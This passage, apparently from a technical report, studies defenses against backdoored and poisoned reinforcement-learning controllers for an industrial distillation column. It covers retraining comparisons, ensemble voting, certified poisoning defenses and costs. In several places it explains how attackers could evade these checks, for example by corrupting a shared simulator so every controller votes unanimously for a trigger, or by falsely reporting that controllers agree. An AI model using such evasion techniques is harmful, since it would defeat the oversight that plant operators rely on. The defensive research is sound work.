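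An attacker can also corrupt both parties one after the other. The two backdoors must have the same trigger and the same effect, or the controllers will disagree when either trigger appears. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, 2025) tested a related method, in which a customer repeats some training steps at several cloud providers and compares the updates. Half the providers were malicious, and each inserted its own backdoor. The method identified 99.6% of them, but it assumes that some providers are honest. At a plant, the person best placed to corrupt both parties may be the employee who sends them the logs. Someone who controls the computer that compares the controllers does not need to reach the second party, because they can falsely report that the controllers agree.

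### Why honest retraining gives different controllers

A mismatch between the retrained controller and the original is no more conclusive than a match, because two honest training runs rarely produce the same controller. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's results. The averages differed so much that a standard statistical test would have indicated two different algorithms (p = 0.0016).

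Changing the training software adds further variation. Henderson and colleagues also ran three published implementations of one algorithm, TRPO, on the same robot with the same network design. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. If a plant's second party used different software, a gap of this size could appear without any tampering.

Later work confirms that the seed affects the result of training. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, built a training system for simulated drones in which five runs with the same seed produced identical files. When the seed differed between runs, none of the five runs' files were identical, and the standard deviation of the final scores was 7% of the mean.

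Controllers trained with different random seeds can learn different strategies. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robots learned to insert a peg into a hole, and with some seeds they learned to turn the peg by dropping and catching it. This worked in simulation but often failed on real hardware. A column controller might learn to save steam with many small valve movements under one seed and a few large ones under another. An engineer who saw only the vendor's version could easily mistake an honest strategy for sabotage, or the reverse.

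Physical trials also add noise. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes tests in which the same trained model controlled a robot arm twice from the same starting positions. In 40 of 120 cases, one attempt succeeded and the other failed. If one column controller uses 2% more steam than another during a week's trial, the weather may have caused the difference.

In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) tried to make separate training runs more alike. Their training program estimates the value of each action twice. Where the estimates differ, it keeps the controller's choices more random so that separate runs do not settle early on different behaviors. Across 18 simulated tasks, this reduced the differences between runs by up to a factor of about 100 and required modestly more training. If both parties used the method, a tampered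 controller might stand out more clearly. But Hussing and colleagues measured the differences only in states that the controllers normally visit, which an attacker would avoid.

A stricter approach would bring back something like a compiler's expected output. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses a definition in which a training method A is ρ-replicable if

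Pr[A(S₁; r) ≠ A(S₂; r)] ≤ ρ

where S₁ and S₂ are separate samples of data from the same source and r stands for the random numbers that both runs use internally. With ρ = 1%, two honest parties with separate data would obtain identical controllers at least 99 times in 100, so a mismatch would be strong evidence that something was wrong. The paper applies this to problems with a linear structure, which is much simpler than the column's neural network.

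### Looking for suspicious differences

Engineers can also search for states in which the controllers disagree, instead of waiting for one to turn up in the logs. With controllers π₁ and π₂, they would look for the sensor readings x that make

|π₁(x) − π₂(x)|

as large as possible, within the range of each sensor. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, apply this idea to a customer who orders the same model from two providers. Their program searches for a change to the input that drives the two models apart. It then retrains the models slightly to distinguish a planted trigger from the accidental weak spots that ordinary networks also have. They report better detection than earlier methods for image and language models. They assume that a dishonest provider does not know the detection method and does not interfere with it, and they list the case in which both models have backdoors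 as one possible outcome.

For the column, such a search would find many harmless disagreements between the two controllers. For example, if neither was trained on cold start-ups, one might open the second valve to 70% during a cold start-up and the other to 20%. The search could also miss a trigger confined to a 0.1-degree window, because results for readings just outside the window may not indicate that it is close.

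To judge a disagreement, the plant needs to know how far untampered controllers usually differ. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. Posing as a customer, a consumer protection authority orders a model from a training service and supplies clean data and a fixed recipe. It also trains its own models, some clean and some with planted backdoors. The suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models, and the authority sets the threshold that best separates its own clean and backdoored models.

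The method often separated the two groups completely. It worked best when the authority measured distance on inputs that the program generated from the models themselves and pushed away from ordinary data. The tests involved image classifiers, and the most reliable version required the service to use a form of training that makes models less sensitive to small input changes. The method needs fewer than 30 models, so for the column controller the training would take at most ten days on one workstation.

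Process engineers can also judge a disagreement by putting the disputed state into the separately built simulator and seeing what each valve setting does. If the vendor's setting would flood the column, it needs correcting whether an attacker or an accident of training produced it. The engineers don't have to prove tampering, but this method works only for states that someone has found and that the simulator represents well.

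### Checking the vendor's controller or replacing it

The plant can keep the second controller as a reference or install it in place of the vendor's. A reference controller need not be efficient enough for production, and an attacker who wants to escape detection has to corrupt both controllers. The plant must investigate disagreements between the two, most of which will have innocent causes.

Installing the second controller avoids that work and protects the plant against a dishonest vendor, but the plant then depends entirely on the second party. Wheeler makes the same point about compilers, noting that if the trusted compiler were always used, an attacker would attack that one instead. The replacement would also need its own months of trials with operators, and its maker would have to support it for years. Installation makes most sense when the plant already has strong reasons to doubt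 the vendor.

A reference controller can also help with hidden waste, for which the plant otherwise has no clean baseline, but it is less useful when the waste is small. Suppose the vendor's controller wastes 3% of its steam and honestly trained controllers vary by 7%, as the scores did in the drone experiment. The vendor's controller would then look like one trained with a slightly unlucky seed. Twenty reference controllers would give a more precise average, but the vendor's controller would still fall within the normal range. The plant could, however, use them to see whether cheaper operation is possible and ask the vendor to match the best one.

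### Who could be the second party

A second party that builds more for itself needs less from the vendor but more from the plant. It needs the simulator, reward code and training program to rerun the vendor's files, and these may be the vendor's main trade secrets. If it builds its own simulator, it needs the plant's logs and design data instead. A competitor could use 500 days of logs to estimate production rates, feed quality and energy use. At Yokkaichi, a second party would have had to replace nearly everything that Yokogawa supplied.

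A rival vendor has the skills to train a controller and probably has its own simulator and algorithm, so its controller could be very independent of the original. But the rival also has a commercial interest in finding fault with a competitor. The plant can limit this conflict of interest by running the comparison itself, so that the rival delivers a controller but never receives the original vendor's. The rival would still see the plant's data, and a confidentiality agreement protects that data only as far as the plant can enforce it.

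A national laboratory could serve as the second party because it has no competing product to sell. Wheeler similarly proposes that government agencies, or organisations they sponsor, could check important compilers and publish the hashes of the files that pass. The source code could stay confidential, and anyone who distrusted one agency could ask another. For controllers, this arrangement best suits rerunning a vendor's files, because the result either matches or doesn't. Retraining a column controller would serve fewer users than checking a compiler, because each controller serves one column unless many sites use the same design.

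A commercial test house could spread the cost of its tools and specialist staff over many customers. But if it used the same simulator and training library for all of them, a corruption in either one could affect every reference controller it produced. It should therefore disclose its components so that each plant can check them against the vendor's list. The plant, not the vendor, should hire and pay the test house, because a test house that depends on vendors for work has a reason to overlook awkward differences.

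Operators of similar columns could instead form a consortium. Its members understand the process, and each has data from its own instruments that an outsider would find hard to obtain. But data from another column would need adjustment for differences in equipment and feed, and members who compete may not want to share their logs. Members may also have bought the same simulator, which would make them less independent of one another than they appear.

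## Cross-checking several separately trained controllers

Engineers who compare two controllers before installation can check only the states they think to test. A plant that runs several controllers side by side, as an ensemble, can compare them every minute, including in a state that activates a backdoor and that nobody foresaw. The plant can notice a disagreement with only two controllers, but with three or more it can also outvote a corrupted one and keep operating, provided the attacker has corrupted only a minority.

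### Votes, medians and alarms

Some controllers choose among a few fixed actions, such as opening a valve by one point, closing it by one point or leaving it alone. The plant can then count each controller's choice as a vote and carry out the action with the most votes.

Valve positions vary continuously, so two uncorrupted controllers rarely output exactly the same number, and a vote would seldom produce a winner. The plant can instead use the median, the middle value when all the outputs are put in order. Suppose three uncorrupted controllers output 41, 42 and 43%, and two corrupted ones output 100%. The valve then goes to the median, 43%, rather than the average, 65%.

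This works for any five requests, as long as no more than two come from corrupted controllers. At most two of the five values can be below the median, so the median cannot be higher than all three honest values. For the same reason, it cannot be lower than all three. The valve therefore stays between the lowest and highest honest requests. In general, an ensemble of 2k + 1 controllers tolerates k corrupted ones. If a third controller in the group of five were corrupted, the median would be a corrupted request and the valve would open fully.

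An attacker can still move the median within the range of the honest controllers' outputs. If the honest controllers had output 41, 42 and 70%, the two corrupted ones could have pushed the median to 70%. The median therefore gives the weakest protection in states where the honest controllers' outputs differ most.

Taking the median setting for each valve separately can also produce a combination that no controller output. For example, if three controllers output (10%, 50%), (50%, 90%) and (90%, 10%) for the column's two valves, the medians are (50%, 50%). The plant can avoid such mixtures by using both settings from a single controller, for example the one whose output is closest to all the others.

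A disagreement alarm measures how far apart the controllers' requests are and hands control to conventional loops if the gap exceeds a threshold. Engineers used this idea long before learned controllers existed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a fixed delay, and backup procedures let the crew land safely. In a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

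Both systems had a safe state to fall back on, and a plant needs one too. At Yokkaichi, where conventional automation had failed, operators would have to take over the two valves by hand, so someone has to be available if the alarm sounds at night.

An alarm also lets a single corrupted controller force the fallback by disagreeing with the others. The plant then loses its steam savings, although the corrupted controller still cannot open the valve fully. A plant that uses the median can keep running through such a disagreement and treat the alarm as a reason to investigate.

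Run-time detectors such as Guo and Huang's PolicyGuard and *BehaviorGuard* need only one controller, but they also need a reference for its normal behaviour. In an ensemble, the controllers serve as references for one another.

### Splitting the data into groups

If all the controllers learn from the same falsified log, they can all learn the same backdoor. The partition method splits the log into separate groups and trains one controller on each, so each group's data can affect only one controller. With nine groups, each of the column's controllers would learn from about 56 of the 500 days, or 80,000 rows.

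Suppose seven of the nine controllers vote to hold the second valve where it is and two vote to open it. In the worst case, an attacker who corrupts a group's data fully controls the vote of the controller trained on that data. The attacker does the most harm by changing a vote from hold to open, which cuts the lead by two.

| Corrupted groups | Votes to hold | Votes to open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 |
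| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

Two corrupted groups cannot change the action, but three can. The general rule is

tolerated groups = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If ties go to the runner-up, the winner's lead is treated as one vote smaller. A unanimous vote of nine controllers tolerates four corrupted groups, the maximum possible with nine.

Operators can also use the rule to check the vote at every step while the plant runs, even when a trigger is present. If the vote is 7 to 2 and they can assume that at most two groups are corrupted, they know that clean data would have led to the same action.

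If the software assigned days to the groups in turn, an attacker who inserted one false day would shift every later day into a different group and so affect all nine controllers. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by computing each recording's group from its own contents. But an altered recording may then land in a different group, so that one group loses a recording and another gains a false one. *COPA* therefore counts a replacement as two changes, and a tolerance of two covers only one replaced recording. A plant could instead assign days by calendar date, which would keep an altered day in its group, provided that the attacker cannot change the dates.

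The protection also depends on how the plant groups its days. A CS-GBA attack on the column's log would need about 25 days of false readings. If the plant scattered its days among the nine groups at random, those 25 days would typically reach eight or nine groups, and the vote would give no protection. If each group were an unbroken block of 55 or 56 days, 25 consecutive false days would reach at most two. But one controller might then learn only from winter data and another only from summer data, so controllers trained on true readings would disagree more often.

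The column controller trains in a simulator, not directly on the log. The plant could fit a separate simulator to each of the nine blocks and train one controller in each simulator. Falsified days would then affect only the controllers trained on their blocks, but a fault in the shared simulation program would be present in all nine simulators.

### What COPA guarantees

COPA, the framework by Wu and colleagues, was the first to compute guarantees of this kind for reinforcement learning from recorded data. It offers three ways to combine the votes:

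- The per-state rule counts only the votes on the current reading.
- The temporal rule adds up the votes from a fixed number of recent steps.
- The dynamic rule chooses at each step how far to look back, up to a limit, and picks the span with the largest average lead.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with six controllers and two possible actions. At the current step the vote is tied at three each, so the per-state rule tolerates no corruption. Over the last seven steps, however, the first action leads by 36 votes to 6, and the temporal rule tolerates two corrupted controllers. The dynamic rule tolerates only one, because an attacker can also influence how many past steps the rule counts.

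Adding up past votes helps when the right action changes slowly. The COPA experiments used two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and a driving simulation called Highway. In Freeway, where the player mostly walks forward across a road, the temporal rules usually gave stronger guarantees. In Highway, an ensemble of 30 controllers changed its action in about 60% of steps under the per-state rule. Adding together the votes of four steps reduced this to 25%, and the score fell from 28.1 to 12.7. A column controller that added up votes this way might react a few minutes late to a sudden downpour.

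The strength of the guarantee varied widely between tasks. With 50 controllers, the action at an average step tolerated about 17 altered recordings in Freeway, 5 to 8 in Highway and about 2 in Breakout. Even a unanimous vote of 50 can tolerate no more than 25 altered recordings. The full datasets contained 121,892 recordings for Freeway and 209,049 for Breakout, so no step could tolerate changes to more than about 0.02% of the recordings in Freeway or 0.01% in Breakout.

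COPA also guarantees a minimum total reward for a whole run. It computes which actions a given amount of poisoning could produce at each step, follows every resulting sequence and reports the lowest total. The number of sequences grows so quickly that the experiments stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. The method also assumes a fixed starting state and an environment in which the same action always has the same effect. A real column doesn't meet that assumption, because the weather and raw material vary.

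Both guarantees cover only altered data. Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on them if an attacker can change the training algorithm itself, as TrojanentRL does.

Members trained on less data may also perform worse. With one of the three training algorithms, a single controller trained on all the data averaged 97.6 points in Breakout, while 50 controllers using the per-state rule averaged 60.3. The size of the loss is uncertain because the single controller's scores had a standard deviation of 117. In Highway there was no loss. In Freeway the ensemble scored 11.0, compared with 12.0 for the single controller, although a few of the ensemble's members failed to learn the game. A plant that adds groups to tolerate more corruption has less data to train each member and must pay for more training.

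### Limiting what any recording can do

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take another approach. The team, which also developed the SCAB attack, uses differential privacy, a technique designed to stop published statistics from revealing any one person's data. At each update, the training program draws a random batch of records, caps the influence of each record or recording, and adds random noise before it changes the weights. The noise hides small differences between datasets, so a few altered records can shift the result only slightly:

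Pr[result with altered data] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result with clean data] + δ

Here ε grows with the number of altered records, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. From this inequality the team derives a lower limit on the expected total reward J:

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(clean) − b·δ)

where b is the largest possible total. If a clean controller expects 100 points, ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, a poisoned one can expect at least 61.

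The team trains 50 controllers with different noise. Their votes show how often this kind of training leads to each action. An action is guaranteed if it would still beat the runner-up after the attacker had lowered its share of the votes and raised the runner-up's as much as possible. This guarantee requires a fixed list of actions, but the guarantee for total reward also covers continuous settings such as valve positions. It also allows for chance events in the environment, so it fits a distillation column better than COPA does.

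Liu and colleagues' method tolerates roughly five to seven times as many altered recordings as COPA before the guaranteed reward falls by half, about 70 against 10 in Freeway and 75 against 16 in Breakout. The improvement looks far larger in the reported percentages, which are 7.17% against 0.008% in Freeway and 2.05% against 0.0075% in Breakout. But COPA's percentages make sense only for the much larger datasets in the original COPA experiments. Liu and colleagues used only 976 recordings for Freeway, and 0.008% of that is less than one recording. They also compared guarantees for single actions, choosing noise levels at which both methods played about equally well. Their method's average tolerance was 58.7 recordings against COPA's 10.1 in Freeway, but only 7.6 against 6.6 in Breakout.

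Adding more noise strengthens the guarantees but makes the controllers perform worse. In Breakout, one algorithm's average score fell from 385 without noise to 268 at the highest level tested. For a simulated running robot, the only task with continuous actions, it fell from 96.5 to 83.4. At a medium noise level, the robot scored 87.0 with clean training data and 61.0 when the team attacked the data by reversing the rewards in 20% of the recordings, still far above the guaranteed minimum of 23.2.

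A guarantee on total reward does little to rule out a rare backdoor. If a trigger appears on the column for ten minutes a year, it is present only 0.002% of the time. The expected total would hardly change even if the valve opened fully each time, unless the reward code imposed an enormous penalty for it. The guarantee for single actions is more useful here because the plant can check it in the current state.

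The training program must also actually add the noise, and the attacker must not know the noise in advance. A plant can meet both conditions with a replay audit in which the parties choose the seed only after sealing the data.

| Guarantee | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five | One valve position stays within the honest range | At most two corrupted controllers |
| COPA, single action | One action from a fixed list, in one state | A limited number of altered recordings, clean training software |
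| COPA, total reward | The lowest total for one run | The same, plus a fixed start and no chance events |
| Differential privacy, single action | One action from a fixed list, with 99.9% confidence | A limited number of altered records, properly added noise |
| Differential privacy, total reward | The expected total, also for continuous actions | The same, plus a known range of possible totals |

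*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies partition and voting to language models. It compares a single model with an ensemble of 20 after an attacker has manipulated 10% of the training data. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against the single model and 1.49% of the time against the ensemble. The ensemble withstood more poisoning than its guarantee covered, as did Liu and colleagues' robot.

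### Programs that fail together

All these guarantees depend on a limit to how many members are corrupted or wrong at once. Engineers once hoped to provide that limit through N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program and the system uses the majority's output. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 inputs and the failures are independent, two or more fail on the same input about three times in a million.

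Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment tested this hope. Working separately, 27 students each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have coincided on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with more than 99% confidence.

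About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. For example, one part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first failed every time the second did. Programs from different universities also shared failures, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. The researchers suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

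Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says they described it inaccurately. The original paper rejected independence only for this one program, and it did not call voting useless. A vote among all 27 versions would have been right on all of the million inputs, since no more than eight ever failed together.

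When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, single programs failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, while majority votes of three failed on 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three only 419 times. But the 95th percentile barely changed, from 429 failures to 419, because many programs made the same geometrical mistake, and two programs with that mistake outvote a correct third. They drew a circle through three points when they should have found the smallest circle that contains them.

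Engineers cannot easily prove by testing that a plant's controllers fail independently. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. To show with 95% confidence that two controllers fail together less than once in a billion readings, engineers would need about three billion independent readings without a joint failure, which would take about 5,700 years at one reading a minute.

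### A unanimous vote for the backdoor

Knight and Leveson studied unintentional mistakes, but an attacker can produce shared failures on purpose by corrupting something that every member uses. If all nine column controllers train in one simulator altered by Daze, they can all learn the same response to the same trigger. When the trigger appears, they vote 9 to 0 to open the valve. The disagreement alarm stays silent, and the vote formula gives the action the highest possible tolerance, four corrupted data groups. That result is correct, but it covers only corrupted data groups. Here the corruption is in the simulator, and every data group may be clean.

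Taking the median of the controllers' outputs fails in the same way. Five controllers trained in the same simulator give no more protection than one if that simulator is compromised. Using different random seeds makes controllers without a backdoor differ, but it does not remove a backdoor that increases reward in training under every seed.

To withstand one bad simulator, a plant with five controllers therefore has to limit how many train in each simulator. With two simulators, at least three controllers must share one, and those three control the median. With three simulators, the plant can train two controllers in the first, two in the second and one in the third, so one bad simulator affects at most two. The same rule applies to training libraries. However, an attacker who corrupts one simulator and one library may affect three or four controllers. The plant can reduce this risk by giving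 controllers that share a simulator the same library, which leaves three complete, separate training pipelines.

All five controllers read the same 20 sensors, so a falsified temperature reading gives all of them a false input. They also share the program that takes the median. This program needs only a few lines of code, so engineers can read it in full. Like the output limits, it should run outside the controllers' packages.

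### When honest controllers disagree

The more the controllers differ in their training, the more often they will disagree even when none of them is faulty. Averaging their outputs can then be dangerous. Suppose a pipe vibrates badly when the column's first valve is between 40 and 50% open. One controller has learned to stay below that range and outputs 30%, and another has learned to stay above it and outputs 60%. Both positions are safe, but their average, 45%, falls within the range that causes vibration. With an odd number of controllers, the median position for a single valve is always one that a controller output, so using the median avoids this problem.

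Some designers of ensembles restrict blending for this reason. *Fuzzy Ensembles of Reinforcement Learning Policies for Robotic Systems with Varied Parameters* (2023) combines controllers trained for robots with different physical properties. It admits two controllers to the ensemble only if they differ by less than a threshold, and it states that members must be coordinated for the group to outperform them individually. Coordination makes blending safer but the members less independent. If engineers tune each new controller until it behaves like a corrupted one, they may copy the corruption.

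Controllers disagree most in rare states. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020) used an ensemble to make driving decisions and switched to a safe action whenever the members' estimates differed too much. The estimates still differed widely for rare events that had been included in training, because the networks had seldom been updated on them. A plant will therefore get false alarms during cold start-ups and unusual weather. But an attacker would also choose rare states to trigger a backdoor, so falling back on conventional control in all of them prevents many backdoors from acting.

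The number of false alarms depends on the threshold. If uncompromised controllers disagree by more than the threshold in one minute out of 1,000, a column that receives new settings every minute will hand over control once or twice a day. Engineers can set the threshold from a few months of trial operation, but they have to guess how large a disagreement an attack would cause.

The closest tests to process control come from electricity grids and laboratories. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, simulated a local grid with solar panels, batteries and diesel generators. A single network chooses the settings, and several others, called critics, estimate the costs that would follow. Zhang separates two kinds of uncertainty. If the critics' estimates all show that the result could vary, for example because cloud cover is hard to predict,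 the learned controller remains in use. If their estimates differ, the situation is probably unfamiliar, and a conventional optimisation program takes over. An operator has to set the method's tolerance for missed detections.

Zhang counts cyberattacks on live data among the anomalies that the method should detect. A backdoor planted during training is different because the critics learn from the same stored experience as the controller. If a corrupted simulator has rewarded the triggered action thousands of times, the critics will probably rate it highly too.

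*SAFE-CHEM* (2026) describes an ensemble for laboratory robots that handle chemicals. It averages the members' actions and treats large differences between them as a sign of danger. All members learn from the same expert demonstrations and differ only in their starting weights, which helps with unfamiliar situations but not with falsified demonstrations. *Distributed Ensembles of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Electricity Control* (2022) found that ensembles were less sensitive to chance than single controllers and could earn more reward. It did not establish how reliable disagreement between members is as a warning.

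The handover itself can disturb the process. Two controllers that each keep the column stable can still make it oscillate if the plant switches between them too often. For example, each may let the liquid level rise a little before bringing it down, and if every switch comes during the rise, the level keeps climbing. A corrupted controller could cause such switching by departing from the others' outputs every few minutes.

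A delay and two separate thresholds prevent most of this. The plant might hand over control only when the requests have differed by more than 10 percentage points for three minutes, and return it only after they have stayed within 5 points for an hour. If the second valve is limited to 2 points a minute, as imagined earlier, a corrupted controller could move it by at most 6 points during the delay. The PID loop should also start from the valve's current position so that the valve doesn't jump at the handover.

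## What the four measures cost

A plant that adopts all four measures signs its files, repeats each training run, pays a second party to build another simulator, and trains nine controllers instead of one. For the column controller, the extra computing would cost about $23 at each retraining and the extra work about $17,000, most of which would go to the second party.

These totals combine three kinds of figures. Measured figures come from experiments. Quoted figures come from sellers, project owners or regulators. Assumed figures are guesses for an invented plant.

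### What a training run costs

The 8-hour run is an assumption, and some measured training times are shorter and others longer. The controller in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* trained in about 10 minutes on a laptop. *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for managing data centres in several locations, took about 12 hours on eight processor cores to train a controller that schedules computing jobs, though its cooling controllers usually need less time.

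Much of the difference comes from the simulator. *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (2026) timed simulations of moving fluids at 1.2 to 16.7 seconds a step. Training a controller for 50,000 steps therefore takes 17 hours in the fastest simulation and 232 hours in the slowest.

Fusion research shows the same effect. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for TCV, a Swiss tokamak, which is a machine that confines hot plasma with magnets. Their physics simulator took about 2 seconds a step, so a simulated experiment of 10,000 steps took more than five hours. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, training for one task took 40 hours. They cut this to about 10 hours by using some copies to train on only part of the experiment.

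*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) replaced the physics simulator with a trained model, and its controller was ready in 22 minutes. A plant that did this would save computing time but would have to sign and audit a second trained model.

Two other projects set limits on computing time in advance. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for electricity grids, allowed each run 48 hours on a server without using a GPU. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) allowed seven days of GPU time in total.

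The cloud provider Nebius raised its prices on 1 October 2026. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* gives the new hourly rates as $4.50 for an H100 GPU, $0.015 for a virtual processor core and $0.0045 for a gibibyte of memory. Assuming 4 gibibytes per core, a core and its memory cost $0.033 an hour.

| Controller | Training | Price at these rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical process | 10 minutes on a laptop (measured) | Under $0.10 |
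| HL-3 tokamak | 22 minutes on one GPU (measured) | Under $2 |
| Data-centre job scheduling | 12 hours on 8 cores (measured) | $3 |
| Electricity grid | 48 hours on one server, assumed to have 16 cores (limit) | $25 |
| TCV tokamak, faster method | 10 hours on 1,000 cores, simulators only (measured) | $330 |
| Semiconductor factory | 7 days of GPU time (limit) | $760 |
| Fluid flow, slowest simulator | 232 hours on one GPU (measured) | $1,040 |

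The table uses the H100 price for every GPU, although several of the projects used cheaper ones. Buyers can also find lower prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 an hour for actual rentals in mid-October, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53.

Language models cost far more to train. Open-1B trained on 48 GPUs for 29.5 days, which would cost about $153,000 at $4.50 per GPU-hour. Donaghy and colleagues measured conventional software at 5.2 times the speed, which would reduce the cost to under $30,000.

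### Official estimates for comparable duties

The closest official figures for staff time are for American electricity companies. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts their mandatory security standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC's Order No. 850 (2018) approved standards for supply-chain security, one of which requires the companies to verify the source and integrity of software if the supplier provides a way to do so.

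FERC estimated that each utility would spend 546 hours, or $44,226, writing a supply-chain plan and 50 hours, or $4,050, on procedures for verifying software. Updating the plan would take 30 hours a year. FERC (2026) still estimates 30 hours for this, now at a cost of $2,319. It also estimates about 340 hours, or $26,300, a year for a newer standard on detecting unusual network activity.

A rule in the Federal Register (2026) strengthens security at less critical sites. FERC expects it to take each company 154 hours over three years, at $97 an hour, and expects small companies to spend about $19,000 more to implement it.

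The hour estimates cover paperwork, so they are best read as minimums. FERC had wanted the 2018 standards to take effect after 12 months, reasoning that they prescribed procedures, not technology. Utilities replied that they would need technical upgrades and time to budget for them, and FERC agreed to 18 months. FERC (2025) has since ordered NERC to strengthen the supply-chain standards, again within 18 months, but gave no cost per utility because it will consider the new standards separately.

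### A budget for the column controller

Suppose the plant trains the controller twice a year on a rented eight-core machine at $0.26 an hour. The plant's own engineers cost $100 an hour, close to FERC's figure of $97, and outside specialists cost $200. The labor rates and the working hours in the next table are assumptions, except for 50 of the 90 hours for signing, which are FERC's figure for verification procedures.

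| Measure | One-off work | One-off cost | Work at each retraining | Cost of that work | Computing at each retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 90 hours, own staff | $9,000 | 4 hours, own staff | $400 | Minutes, under $1 |
| Replay audit | 100 hours, own staff | $10,000 | 8 hours, outside auditor | $1,600 | 8 hours, $2 |
| Independent retraining | 650 hours, second party | $130,000 | 60 hours, second party | $12,000 | 8 hours, $2 |
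| Ensemble of nine | 300 hours, own staff | $30,000 | 30 hours, own staff | $3,000 | 72 hours, $19 |
| Total | | $179,000 | | $17,000 | $23 |

The second simulator also needs a licence and regular adjustment as the column changes, at an assumed cost of $25,000 a year. In total, the four measures cost a one-time $179,000 plus $59,000 a year, or $474,000 over five years, of which computing is about $230. A single training run would have to last eight months for computing to cost as much as the people.

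Signing takes the computer minutes at most, and the four hours are for two engineers to review the changes since the last version. In a replay audit, the auditor spends most of the time preparing the machine and writing up the result, while the run can take place overnight. Most of the one-off work is making the training deterministic.

Bitwise reproducible training would hardly change the computing bill. If the Open-1B slowdowns carried over, which is doubtful for such a small network, a run would take 42 to 98 hours and cost $11 to $26. Training all nine ensemble members this way would cost at most $232. The main expense would be programmers' time to rewrite the simulator, if its vendor allowed that. The plant would also need either a licence for Gensyn's RepOps library or a substitute. The table leaves out the costs of both the rewrite and the library.

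Signing and replay audits together cost $39,000 over five years, or $99,000 with the ensemble. Independent retraining costs another $375,000. The nine ensemble members in this budget share one simulator. A plant that wants three separate training pipelines instead can use the second party's pipeline as one of them, but the third would add another $375,000 over five years.

### The price of a second simulator

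The budget allows 500 hours, or $100,000, for building the second simulator, but published prices suggest that the actual cost could be very different. Harbud, in *Managing training simulator projects*, puts a detailed simulator for training plant operators at about $1 million and a year's work. That can exceed 20% of what a plant pays for its control and safety systems combined. This older figure is an upper limit for the column, because operators train on a model of a whole process, while the controller needs a model of only the column. The cost could be much lower if a rival vendor already owns a suitable simulator.

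| Assumption | Low value | Five-year total | High value | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of building the second simulator | $0 | $374,000 | $1 million | $1,374,000 |
| Retraining | Once a year | $389,000 | Every month | $1,324,000 |
| Outside specialists | $100 an hour | $341,000 | $400 an hour | $740,000 |
| Computing | As quoted | $474,000 | 100 times as quoted | $497,000 |

The total cost depends most on the simulator's price, and almost as much on how often the plant retrains the controller. If computing cost 100 times as much, the total would rise by only 5%.

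A plant owner might compare these sums with the price of the control project. Control Global's *MPC saves energy at oilseed processing plant* gives a price of $125,000 and a calculated return of $162,000 a year for one project using model predictive control, a common form of APC. The figures date from 2015 and come from the company that did the work. If the column project had a similar price and return, five years of signing and replay audits would cost less than three months' savings. Independent retraining would cost more than two years' savings, which is hard to justify for one column with two valves. If ten sites installed the same controller and shared the cost of retraining, each would pay $37,500.

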